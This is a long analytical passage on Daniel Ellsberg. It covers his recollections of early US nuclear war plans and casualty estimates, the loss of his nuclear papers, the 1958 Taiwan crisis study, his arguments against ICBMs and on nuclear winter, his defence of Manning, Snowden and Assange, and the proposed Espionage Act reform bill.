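The first war plan of this kind was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for 1962, or SIOP-62. The government has released official histories of it but, according to the National Security Archive, has never declassified any edition of the plan itself. The best check on Ellsberg's figures is a Joint Chiefs report from June 1961, which Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes. Ellsberg gives his own breakdown in the film *An Ordinary Insanity* (2026).

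| Where people would die | Ellsberg's recollection | Joint Chiefs' report, June 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China | 325 million | about 212 million |
| Soviet satellite states | 100 million | Poland alone: about 2.6 million |
| Western Europe, from fallout | 100 million | no figure reported |
| Neutral and other neighbouring countries | 100 million | no figure reported |

The first gap may partly reflect different time periods, since Ellsberg's total included deaths over six months. His figure for the satellites is harder to accept, because 100 million was roughly their entire population at the time. The total of 600 million rests on his memory of the graph, which he could still redraw four decades later. Official estimates also varied with the scenario. According to the National Security Archive (2014), Kennedy heard in a July 1961 briefing that a war beginning with a Soviet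 surprise attack would kill 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within one month.

The records support his description of the targets more firmly. The June report listed nearly all Soviet cities of 50,000 people or more, and the full force would have struck 295 cities. The report's estimate of 104 million Chinese deaths implies attacks on China's cities too, but does not prove that planners meant to hit every large one. According to the National Security Archive, SIOP-62 assigned three bombs to a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, each four times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me".

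Declassified instructions from Eisenhower to his senior commanders confirm that he delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons. The evidence that this authority reached individual bases comes mainly from Ellsberg's interviews. In *Excerpts from The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg wrote that every later president had "almost certainly" kept some form of this arrangement, but he told Fresh Air that he did not know whether it still existed.

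He also argued that planners had built the American force mainly to strike first in a crisis and destroy enough Soviet weapons to limit the damage to the United States, and that deterring a surprise attack was never its main purpose. The June report suggests that a first strike would have failed to do this. The Chiefs expected a pre-emptive attack to severely damage only 42% of the Soviet Union's long-range attack forces, which left plenty for retaliation.

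### How he lost the papers

Ellsberg knew all this for eight years before he copied anything. He spent the first year trying to improve the plan from inside, and in May 1961 he drafted new guidance for the Pentagon. He later considered this kind of internal dissent close to useless, and he concedes in *An Ordinary Insanity* that his version would have been no less destructive if carried out. Mecklin, in *Daniel Ellsberg on dismantling the doomsday machine*, quotes his harsher verdict on himself and his RAND colleagues: "Unintentionally, yet inexcusably, we made our country and the world less safe." He told The Vindicator that he should have gone public with the graph in 1961.

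Ellsberg copied at least as many nuclear pages as the 7,000 in the Vietnam study, according to Norris (2018) in *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age*. In an interview reposted by Black Agenda Report, Ellsberg said the war plans material was essentially his own notes, with some verbatim extracts. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) reports that the collection also included his notes on the Cuban missile crisis.

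Ellsberg decided to release the Vietnam papers first, which Undark quotes him as calling a "tactical judgment." The United States was bombing Vietnam at the time, and he hoped to shorten the war. He planned to publish the nuclear papers once the first leak had had its effect and his trial was over, and he expected to spend the rest of his life in prison for it.

Ellsberg gave the nuclear papers to his brother Harry, who hid them in his compost heap. After FBI agents poked around in it, Harry put the papers in a green rubbish bag inside a box and buried it at the local dump, with an old iron stove on top to mark the place. In the summer of 1971, Tropical Storm Doria hit the dump and moved the stove about 100 yards. Harry searched for a year or two, once with a mechanical digger, and found many green bags but not the papers. Ellsberg had made several copies of the Vietnam study, but apparently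 had no second set of the nuclear papers.

Ellsberg's decision to release the Vietnam papers first was reasonable, because people were dying in Vietnam every day and a nuclear war might never happen. Leaving the more important nuclear papers in one hiding place was a much worse decision.

Without the papers he had little proof, and his full account, *The Doomsday Machine*, did not appear until 2017. He rebuilt the story from memory, surviving notes and records that the government had since declassified, many at his request. Much of the book's content was already public. His memoir *Secrets* had included the casualty estimate 15 years earlier, and Ellsberg (2009) began to publish his nuclear recollections online in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*. But he had kept to himself that he had copied the papers and lost them. Graff (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg's Doomsday Machine*, complained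 that readers got a "travelogue" of the nuclear system instead of a new leak. Ellsberg didn't defend the delay, saying "I shouldn't have waited" in History News Network's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers He Didn't Get*.

### The Taiwan study

One secret study of a nuclear crisis survived. Morton Halperin wrote it for RAND in 1966, about China's shelling of islands held by Taiwan in 1958. The government released a version in 1975 with dozens of pages censored. Ellsberg put the full text on his website in 2017, but his publisher's lawyers worried about liability, so he mentioned it in the book only in a footnote, without quoting it. Hardly anyone noticed, and in May 2021 he took the study to Charlie Savage of the New York Times.

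*Risk of Nuclear War Over Taiwan in 1958 Said to Be Greater* (Savage, 2021) describes what the censors had removed. General Laurence Kuter, the top Air Force commander in the Pacific, wanted permission to use atomic bombs on mainland China at the start of any fighting. He favoured hitting only airfields at first, because this might forestall "some misguided humanitarian's intention" to keep the war conventional. Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that if the airfield strikes failed, there would be no alternative to nuclear strikes as far north as Shanghai. He expected nuclear retaliation against Taiwan and possibly Okinawa, and thought the United States had to accept that if its policy was to defend the islands.

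Eisenhower resisted and chose to use conventional weapons first, but the study reports a "unanimous belief" that nuclear strikes would have to follow quickly unless China stopped, which it did. Historians already knew that Washington had considered using the bomb, but Odd Arne Westad, a Cold War historian at Yale, told Savage that the pages convinced him it had come closer to doing so than he had thought. The officials may have overestimated the risk of Soviet retaliation because they did not understand the growing split between Moscow and Beijing.

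Ellsberg gave two reasons for drawing attention to the study at 90. Tension over Taiwan was rising, and he assumed that the Pentagon was again planning for a war it might lose without nuclear weapons. He also wanted the government to prosecute him, so that he could ask the Supreme Court whether the Espionage Act may punish someone who informs the public. The Justice Department never charged him. He had told the BBC's *The 90-year-old whistleblower tempting prosecution* (2021) that it had "a real chance of losing" and would probably be reluctant to prosecute.

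This disclosure carried little risk because the plans were 63 years old. The delay is also the least excusable of his delays, because the Taiwan study, unlike the papers destroyed in a storm, survived, and he kept it from the public for more than four decades while campaigning against nuclear war.

### Why he wanted to scrap ICBMs

Ellsberg's main practical proposal was for the United States to get rid of its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), 400 of which stand ready in underground silos. Russia knows where the silos are and has missiles accurate enough to destroy them. If warning systems report an attack, the president has about ten minutes to launch the ICBMs or risk losing them. Nobody can recall a missile in flight, and it lands in roughly half an hour. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and bombers can take off and circle for hours while officials work out what is happening.

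In 1979 American screens falsely showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed a simulation into the live warning system. Officers identified the mistake before they telephoned William Perry, a senior Pentagon official who later became defence secretary. In *An Ordinary Insanity*, Ellsberg says Perry told him that if the report had seemed real, he would have advised firing 200 or perhaps 400 missiles at the Soviet ICBMs.

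In 1983 a Soviet warning centre reported five missiles on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he privately thought the odds were about even. This case supports Ellsberg's proposal more directly than he noted. The system showed launches from American soil, so if the United States had had no land-based missiles, Petrov's superiors could have dismissed the report immediately.

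Supporters of ICBMs reply that the silos make a disarming attack extremely difficult. An enemy would have to fire hundreds of accurate warheads at the American interior, and the Defense Department's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review concluded that only Russia could attempt it. Without the silos, an enemy could destroy everything except the submarines at sea by hitting a handful of bomber and naval bases. ICBMs also provide a backup if an enemy finds a way to track submarines. A president does not have to launch them on warning, since the other forces could still retaliate after the silos were destroyed.

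Ellsberg answered that the submarines already deter an attack, so the silos add danger without adding safety. A strike on Washington would not prevent retaliation either, because presidents had delegated the authority to order it. His argument is convincing while submarines remain hidden, but he called them "invulnerable", and nobody can promise that for the next 50 years. The reply that presidents can simply wait is weaker than it looks, because the United States has little reason to keep its ICBMs on ten-minute alert if it intends to let an enemy destroy them before it responds. Taking them off alert, which Ellsberg also proposed, would remove much of the danger while keeping the missiles in case submarines become vulnerable.

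Ellsberg blamed the missiles' survival on money. *An Ordinary Insanity* puts the cost of their replacement, the Sentinel, at $132 billion, with the work spread across 35 states. That spending may explain why Congress keeps funding the missiles, but it does not refute the military case for them.

### Would 98% of people starve?

Ellsberg thought a false alarm could kill nearly everyone by causing a nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that washes smoke out of the air. The soot could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Scientists first described the effect in 1983, so the planners of 1961 did not know about it. In *An Ordinary Insanity*, Ellsberg says 98% of humanity would starve to death within a year.

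The leading study of the question, published by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues in Nature Food in August 2022, gives a lower figure. In their worst case, a war between the United States and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, international food trade stops, and about 5.3 billion people have no food by the end of the second year. That is roughly 80% of the 6.7 billion in their model, and direct deaths from the explosions would raise the share to about 85%. Ellsberg's figure is therefore too high, and his timescale too short, even by the standards of researchers who take nuclear winter very seriously.

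He could not have seen their result, because he recorded the interview in November 2021 (Solomon, 2026, *Daniel Ellsberg vs. "Ordinary Insanity"*). The film-makers had four years to correct the number. Solomon's article links to the Nature Food study just before quoting the 98% claim.

The study's worst case is uncertain because nobody knows how much soot would rise that high. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and others objected that the simulation modeled a suburb with too little fuel and stopped too soon. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later found that the outcome depends heavily on how much material burns in each city. The effects of a war between the United States and Russia, which would burn far more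 cities, remain uncertain.

Newer research is still uncertain. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University estimated that the worst case would cut world maize production by about 80%, but they too had to assume how much soot would rise. A US National Academies report requested by Congress and released the same year found large uncertainties at almost every step from the first fires to the failed harvests. In *Daniel Ellsberg's Moral Acuity Is More Necessary Than Ever*, Solomon (2024) writes that Ellsberg had asked for a study like this in a 2019 letter to every member of Congress, though he wanted it to use the Pentagon's real attack plans. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

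His argument against ICBMs does not depend on the 98% figure. Hundreds of millions of deaths from a false alarm would be reason enough to want more than ten minutes to decide whether to launch.

### A secret with no deadline

Ellsberg saw the same failure in nuclear planning as in Vietnam, with decent people serving a policy they hid from the public. He described the planners he knew, including himself, as "normal, ordinary" analysts and officers. In WTTW's *Daniel Ellsberg Reveals Secrets of America's 'Doomsday Machine'* (2017), he writes that people who know the war plans keep quiet to protect their clearances, access and chances of later consulting work.

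During a war, an insider can see the harm done by delaying a leak, because there are votes, escalations and daily deaths. A nuclear plan may sit in a safe for decades. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone carries out a plan that would kill 600 million people. That is an average of 600,000 deaths a year. A leak that cut that risk by 1% would save 6,000 lives a year on average, more than enough to justify one person's imprisonment. But leaking next year always seems as good as leaking this year, so an official can postpone it indefinitely without ever deciding against it.

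A crisis supplies a deadline, but it is also the most dangerous time to speak. If Ellsberg had published the graph during the Berlin crisis of 1961, he would have told Moscow that a clash over the city could trigger an all-out American first strike. That might have frightened both sides into caution, or it might have tempted Soviet leaders to strike first. Ellsberg says in *An Ordinary Insanity* that the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov believed in 1983 that an American first strike was coming and was preparing for it. In the example above, a leak that raised the risk by a hundredth would take as many lives as a successful one would save.

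Norris quotes Admiral Gerald Miller, a former deputy director of the staff that chose the targets, who thought any nation would be "less than smart" to publish its nuclear strategy. Miller was right about target lists, codes and the weak points of a communications system. His view is less convincing when applied to the number of people a plan would kill, because knowing it would not help an enemy to fight. Ellsberg argued that secrecy about the delegation of launch authority weakened deterrence, because an enemy who believed that only the president could order a launch might be tempted to destroy Washington.

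Ellsberg's own later rules would have allowed him to disclose only part of what he copied. A plan to kill 100 million people in allied countries arguably falls within the rules' exception for evidence of crimes, but much of the technical detail in his notes would not. In 1961 he could have given a congressional committee the casualty estimate and the facts about delegation in closed session, as he later did with the diplomatic volumes. Congress votes on nuclear weapons every year, so he would not have had to wait for a crisis.

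## Defending people who have leaked: Manning, Snowden, Assange and the Espionage Act

Ellsberg often said that he identified with Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden more than with anyone else. He defended both, and later Julian Assange, against critics who said the three had failed to follow Ellsberg's example.

### Manning

In 2010 Manning gave WikiLeaks some 250,000 diplomatic cables and 500,000 army reports, according to The New York Review of Books. She also leaked a video of an American helicopter crew shooting civilians, including journalists, in Iraq. Ellsberg (2020), in *My Statement on the Prosecution of Julian Assange*, called the shooting murder, citing his experience as a Marine company commander. He said the army reports resembled those he had written in Vietnam, but that he would have been astonished to find the abuses they described in low-level reports from that war. He concluded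 that such abuses had become routine.

A photograph in Transcend Media Service's *Pentagon Papers Leaker Daniel Ellsberg Testifies in Assange's Defense* (2020) shows him at a protest at Fort Meade, the Maryland base where the army tried Manning. He attended her court-martial in 2013 and publicised the recording FPF released of her court statement. On 30 July a military judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy but convicted her on many other counts, and later sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May. Cindy Cohn writes in her tribute for Common Dreams that Ellsberg first met Manning at an EFF awards ceremony in November 2018, where he told the audience, "I waited 39 years for her to appear in this world."

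### Snowden

Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents in 2013 showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and monitoring internet traffic around the world. Ellsberg wrote in *Edward Snowden*, a Guardian article that June, that no leak in American history had been more important, not even the Pentagon Papers. He argued that the programmes violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and that the secret court and congressional committees meant to supervise them had failed.

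In the same article, Ellsberg accepted that communications intelligence often deserves secrecy. He said he and Manning had chosen not to disclose any, and that Snowden was withholding most of what he had. Defending Snowden's leak therefore depended on Ellsberg's exception for evidence of crimes. The exception fits the phone-records programme well, which a federal appeals court later found illegal. It fits Snowden's disclosures about spying on foreigners less well, because American law largely permits such spying.

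Ellsberg first spoke to Snowden in September 2013, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation, and welcomed him to its board early the next year. Russia granted Snowden asylum in August 2013 and citizenship in 2022, and he has never stood trial.

### Assange

In 2019 American prosecutors charged Assange with 17 Espionage Act offences and one of conspiring to hack a computer, which together carried up to 175 years in prison. The charges covered obtaining Manning's files as well as publishing them. In an interview the next day, reprinted in Truthout's *The Late Daniel Ellsberg's Wish*, Ellsberg said that reporters from every major outlet had asked him for classified documents over the years, and that they were all guilty if asking was a crime.

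Ellsberg gave evidence at Assange's extradition hearing in London on 16 September 2020. He told the court that the WikiLeaks publications of 2010 and 2011 were as important as the Pentagon Papers and that Assange's approach was "the exact opposite of reckless publication". He based this partly on long conversations with Assange while some of the material was still unpublished.

Two years later he revealed to the BBC that he had held all of Manning's files before the press published any of them, as Democracy Now!'s *Daniel Ellsberg Says Assange Gave Him Chelsea Manning War Logs* (2022) reports. Assange had given him a back-up copy, trusting him to release it if the authorities seized everything else. Ellsberg said this made him as indictable as Assange, and he invited the Justice Department to take the question to the Supreme Court in a tweet that Progressive Hub (2022) reproduces. The department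 never charged him. The invitation may have been less risky than it sounded, because prosecutors generally have ten years to bring such charges and he had received the files in 2010.

The revelation also weakens his evidence from 2020. His written statement introduced him as an expert witness who had observed Assange's methods, but did not mention that Assange had relied on him as part of the plan. The court should have known this, though it doesn't make his account of those methods false.

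Ellsberg died in June 2023, before the case against Assange ended. A year later Assange pleaded guilty to one Espionage Act conspiracy charge, was sentenced to time served, and went home to Australia. Because he pleaded guilty, the Supreme Court never considered whether publishers can be punished under the Act.

### The "good" Ellsberg and the "bad" successors

Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who had represented the New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case, contrasted the two leaks in *Why WikiLeaks Is Unlike the Pentagon Papers* (2010). He pointed out that Ellsberg gave the press 43 volumes on a single subject, official deceit about Vietnam, and kept back four on diplomacy. He wrote that WikiLeaks published secrets "simply because they are secret" and that the cables as a whole seemed to show no American misconduct. He was sure that Assange would have published the four volumes too.

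Slate replied that WikiLeaks had so far released 1,942 of its 251,287 cables, less than 1%, whereas Ellsberg had given the press more than 90% of his study. This was a good answer in December 2010, but in September 2011 WikiLeaks published the whole collection without removing names. Abrams was also wrong about misconduct in at least one case. John Goetz, a journalist who had worked on the files for Der Spiegel, told the London court that the cables showed American officials pressing Germany over arrest warrants for the CIA agents who had kidnapped Khalid el-Masri, a German citizen who was then tortured.

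When prosecutors put Abrams's article to him in London, Ellsberg said that Abrams had never discussed his motives with him. He had withheld the diplomatic volumes because he feared that Washington would use their release as a pretext to leave the peace talks. He recalled saying that he wanted to get in the way of the war but not the negotiations. His explanation still confirms Abrams's main point, because Ellsberg had read the documents, predicted a specific harm and withheld the volumes that might cause it. Manning could not have read 750,000 documents. She withheld whole categories of more highly classified material and left WikiLeaks to make most of the remaining choices about what to publish.

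The strongest evidence against WikiLeaks is the exposure of people who had helped American forces or diplomats. Assange Defense (2020), a campaign for Assange's release, reported that Goetz described a "very rigorous redaction process" at the hearing and said WikiLeaks held back 15,000 of the Afghan documents. He blamed the release of the unredacted cables on two Guardian journalists who had printed the file's password in a book. Another website, Cryptome, published the cables first, names included, but WikiLeaks still chose to publish them itself.

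Ellsberg answered that the government had refused to help with redactions and that at Manning's trial it could not name anyone who had died because of the leaks. The prosecutor, James Lewis, replied that some informants had been forced to flee their countries. Ellsberg compared this with a war that he said had created 37 million refugees and killed more than a million people. This was his weakest answer, because the informants had not agreed to bear the risk. Nobody could trace a death to the leaks, but that does not show that publishing the names was safe. The size of the war might justify releasing evidence about it, but not printing informants' names, which add almost nothing to that evidence.

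Ellsberg himself was also less careful than his admirers suggest. He told the court that he had not removed a word from the documents he released, not even the name of a clandestine CIA agent. He knew that people in Vietnam already knew the agent's identity, and he did not want readers to suspect that a deletion hid some justification for the war.

#### Official channels

Malcolm Gladwell made a different case against Snowden in The New Yorker. According to a reply by EFF, he invented a model whistleblower called Daniel Snowberg, an NSA analyst with a doctorate who finds one illegal surveillance order. Snowberg consults lawyers, then a senator, before leaking the order to a newspaper. Gladwell considered Ellsberg, a Harvard graduate who had advised Henry Kissinger, part of this tradition of insiders, and Snowden, who had dropped out of community college, a "radicalized hacker".

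EFF had tried a route close to Snowberg's with a real whistleblower. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, had documents showing that the company was copying internet traffic for the NSA. EFF took him to Washington and approached several senators, but never got a meeting with any of them. It also sued AT&T, but the case ended after Congress granted the company retroactive immunity. EFF concluded that a disclosure should be judged by whether it reveals serious wrongdoing, not by the whistleblower's credentials. Klein's experience supports this, but it has little bearing on Gladwell's better point, that Snowberg disclosed one order while Snowden took a vast archive.

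David Brooks, a New York Times columnist, praised Ellsberg after his death for having gone "through all the hoops" before leaking. But in one of his last interviews, Ellsberg advised, "don't go through channels." He warned that complaining to an inspector general, as the NSA official Thomas Drake had done, only marks an employee as a troublemaker. Yet Ellsberg himself had spent a year and a half seeking hearings in Congress, and his 2010 essay recommended going to Congress with documents. His advice to avoid channels makes sense for internal complaints to the agency responsible for the wrongdoing, but it goes too far as a general rule. A leaker who never tries a lawful route cannot know whether it would have worked, unless others have already tried it and failed.

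#### Flight

In May 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry called Ellsberg a patriot who had gone to court to make his case, and Snowden a coward and a traitor. He said in PBS NewsHour's *Kerry* (2014) that someone who commits civil disobedience should accept the consequences and "not find refuge in authoritarian Russia".

Ellsberg had already answered this in a Washington Post article the previous July. "The country I stayed in was a different America, a long time ago," he wrote, as quoted in The Washington Times (2013). He had hidden for nearly two weeks while newspapers published the Papers, then surrendered and was released on bond the same day. He spent the 23 months before the end of his trial speaking against the war. His reply to Kerry, *Snowden Would Not Get a Fair Trial and Kerry Is Wrong*, predicted that Snowden would await trial in solitary confinement and be unable to speak to the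 public at all. The Los Angeles Times' *Ellsberg and Snowden* (2014) added that Ellsberg's own case was a weak argument for facing trial, since the court freed him only because the government had broken the law.

Snowden would almost certainly have been denied bail after fleeing, though the person who put his chances of bail at zero was his own legal adviser. FPF has since wrongly suggested that nearly all Espionage Act defendants await trial in jail. Drake, for example, remained free until the case against him collapsed.

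Ellsberg showed that Snowden could do more for public debate from abroad, but he did not fully answer Kerry's moral point. Ellsberg had once felt something similar himself, when the draft resister Randy Kehler's willingness to go to prison prompted him to copy the Pentagon Papers. By fleeing, Snowden gave up that kind of moral force and became dependent on a government that jails its own dissidents. But his flight has no bearing on whether the surveillance was legal or whether Americans were entitled to know about it.

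Ellsberg thought it was opportunistic to contrast him with Manning and Snowden. Commentators had denounced him in the 1970s, ignored him for decades, and then begun to praise him when they needed the contrast. He told the London court that, computers aside, he saw "no difference between the charges against me and the charges against Assange". He was mostly right about the charges, but the disclosures differed in ways that matter under his own test, above all in how carefully anyone had checked them for harm.

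### Why he thought no leaker could get a fair trial

Ellsberg had held back many details of his motives until he could testify, because he thought they would carry more weight under oath. When his lawyer, Leonard Boudin, asked why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, the prosecutor objected that the question was irrelevant, and the judge, Matthew Byrne, agreed. Boudin said he had never heard of a case in which a defendant could not tell the jury why he did what he did, and Byrne replied, "Well, you're hearing one now."

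The ruling follows from the Act's wording, which requires a wilful disclosure but no wish to hurt the country. Judges can therefore exclude evidence that a defendant wanted to inform voters. An accidental disclosure would not be wilful, so supporters of Assange overstate the point when they call this "strict liability".

Later judges went further. One barred Drake's defence from using the words "whistleblowing" and "overclassification". Another ruled that prosecutors did not have to show that information leaked by Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, could have damaged national security. Manning's judge did not let her raise her intent or the lack of damage until after the verdict.

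In 1973 Time reported that Ellsberg spent three and a half hours on the stand telling jurors about burned villages, wasted aid money and schools built so badly that a coin could scrape away the walls. He then sat down and wept. After the dismissal, Time's *Pentagon Papers* reported that a majority of the jurors said they would have voted to acquit. Ellsberg wrote in 2020 that he was "certain" he would be convicted if he faced the same charges today. His jury's response suggests that a defendant can sometimes win sympathy without being allowed to explain why he leaked, but no defendant should have to rely on jurors guessing the reason.

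Criminal courts often exclude evidence of motive. A man who robs a bank to pay for his daughter's operation is still guilty of robbery, though a judge can consider his reasons at sentencing. Ellsberg therefore needed to show why the law should treat leaks differently. His best argument is that motive is much of what separates a source who informs voters from a spy who helps an enemy, so a law that ignores motive treats them alike. He also argued that the First Amendment requires a public-interest defence, a question the Supreme Court has never decided.

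### The Ellsberg bill

In 2022 Representative Rashida Tlaib proposed changes to the Espionage Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Ellsberg supported them, saying that no whistleblower charged under the Act since his own prosecution "has had, or could have, a fair trial", as The Dissenter's *Reintroduced Espionage Act Reform Bill Honors Daniel Ellsberg* recalls. She introduced a new version, H.R. 7930, on 12 March 2026 with six co-sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act of 2026* (2026) would make four main changes:

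1. The sections used against leakers would apply only to a "covered person", who has official access to classified information, has signed a non-disclosure agreement and has authority to receive defence material. One section, on receiving such material, would apply only to foreign agents.
2. Prosecutors would have to prove "specific intent to injure the United States or advantage any foreign nation". Knowing that a leak was illegal would no longer be enough to convict.
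3. Defendants would have a right to testify about their purpose, so a judge could not repeat Byrne's ruling.
4. Defendants could win acquittal by showing that they acted to reveal to the public a violation of any law, rule or regulation, including international law. The defence would also cover gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

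Snowden's case shows how these changes would work together. He was a covered person, so prosecutors could still charge him. They would then have to prove that he meant to harm the United States or help another country, and would probably point to his flight to Hong Kong and Russia. He could tell the jury that he wanted Americans to know about the surveillance. He would also have a strong defence under the fourth change for disclosing the phone-records programme, because a court has found that programme illegal. He would depend much more on the intent requirement for the documents about foreign spying. The bill does not specify whether one illegal programme would excuse the release of a whole archive. He would still face a separate charge of stealing government property, which the bill does not change.

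The fourth change matters because a leaker who has no intent to harm the country could still be accused of intending to "advantage any foreign nation". Ellsberg wanted to stop the bombing of Vietnam, which would plainly have benefited the Vietnamese. A prosecutor could call that an intent to help a foreign nation, and Ellsberg would then need the defence for revealing illegality. Oddly, the defence might not have covered the diplomatic volumes, because he gave those to a Senate committee and the text protects only disclosures "to the public".

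Assange never signed an American secrecy agreement, so he would not be a covered person. Chip Gibbons of Defending Rights & Dissent, which helped develop the bill, says it would make it "impossible to charge journalists". That is probably too confident, because the bill does not amend the Act's conspiracy provision. Prosecutors might still accuse a journalist of conspiring with an insider, though they would have to prove the harmful intent. The bill would also not remove the computer-hacking charge against Assange.

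### The case against a public-interest defence

A person can do great damage without intending any. Abrams raised this problem in 2010, when he discussed a court ruling that already required prosecutors to prove harmful intent if the defendant was outside government. He thought Assange might escape punishment under such a test if a jury believed Assange simply wanted secrets exposed, whatever the consequences. The bill would extend the same protection to insiders. An official who published a list of informants out of a sincere belief in total openness could be acquitted, unless prosecutors found another law to use.

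The defence for revealing wrongdoing is also very broad. It applies to a breach of "any" rule, however minor, and does not require the leaker to try official channels, remove names or show that the public benefit outweighed the harm. Ellsberg argued that leaking was justified only if the wrongdoing was grave and the leaker had seriously tried to estimate the damage. Canada's secrecy law has a narrower defence. A court weighs the public interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy, and the accused must normally have gone to the authorities first.

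Governments also worry that a trial about motive would force them to reveal more secrets to show why the leak was harmful. The risk is real, but courts already have procedures for handling classified evidence, and prosecutors can drop charges that would require revealing too much. The objection about harm is stronger. Congress could answer most of it by keeping the right to testify and limiting the defence to disclosures of serious wrongdoing made with reasonable care. That defence would probably cover Ellsberg and much of what Snowden revealed, while a jury would decide about the unredacted names.

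*Tlaib Introduces Bill to Protect Whistleblowers and Journalists* (2026), from Rashida Tlaib's office, lists 21 organisations that support the bill, including FPF, the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International USA. Supporters can write to their members of Congress through FPF's web page *Pass the Ellsberg Act*. The bill has not moved since it was referred to the House Judiciary Committee, according to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation.

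Prosecutors have kept using the Espionage Act. In October 2026 they unsealed charges under it against James Comey, the former FBI director, over an alleged leak to the press in 2016. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Espionage Act* notes that the FBI under Comey had led many investigations of leakers. It also describes the arrest of Ian Brinksman, a former contractor accused of sharing information with a reporter who wrote about Israel's relationship with American intelligence.

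On 6 November, three days after the midterm elections, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New Congress must prioritize press freedom* urged the incoming Congress to pass the bill. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill expires, and Tlaib or another member would have to reintroduce it.
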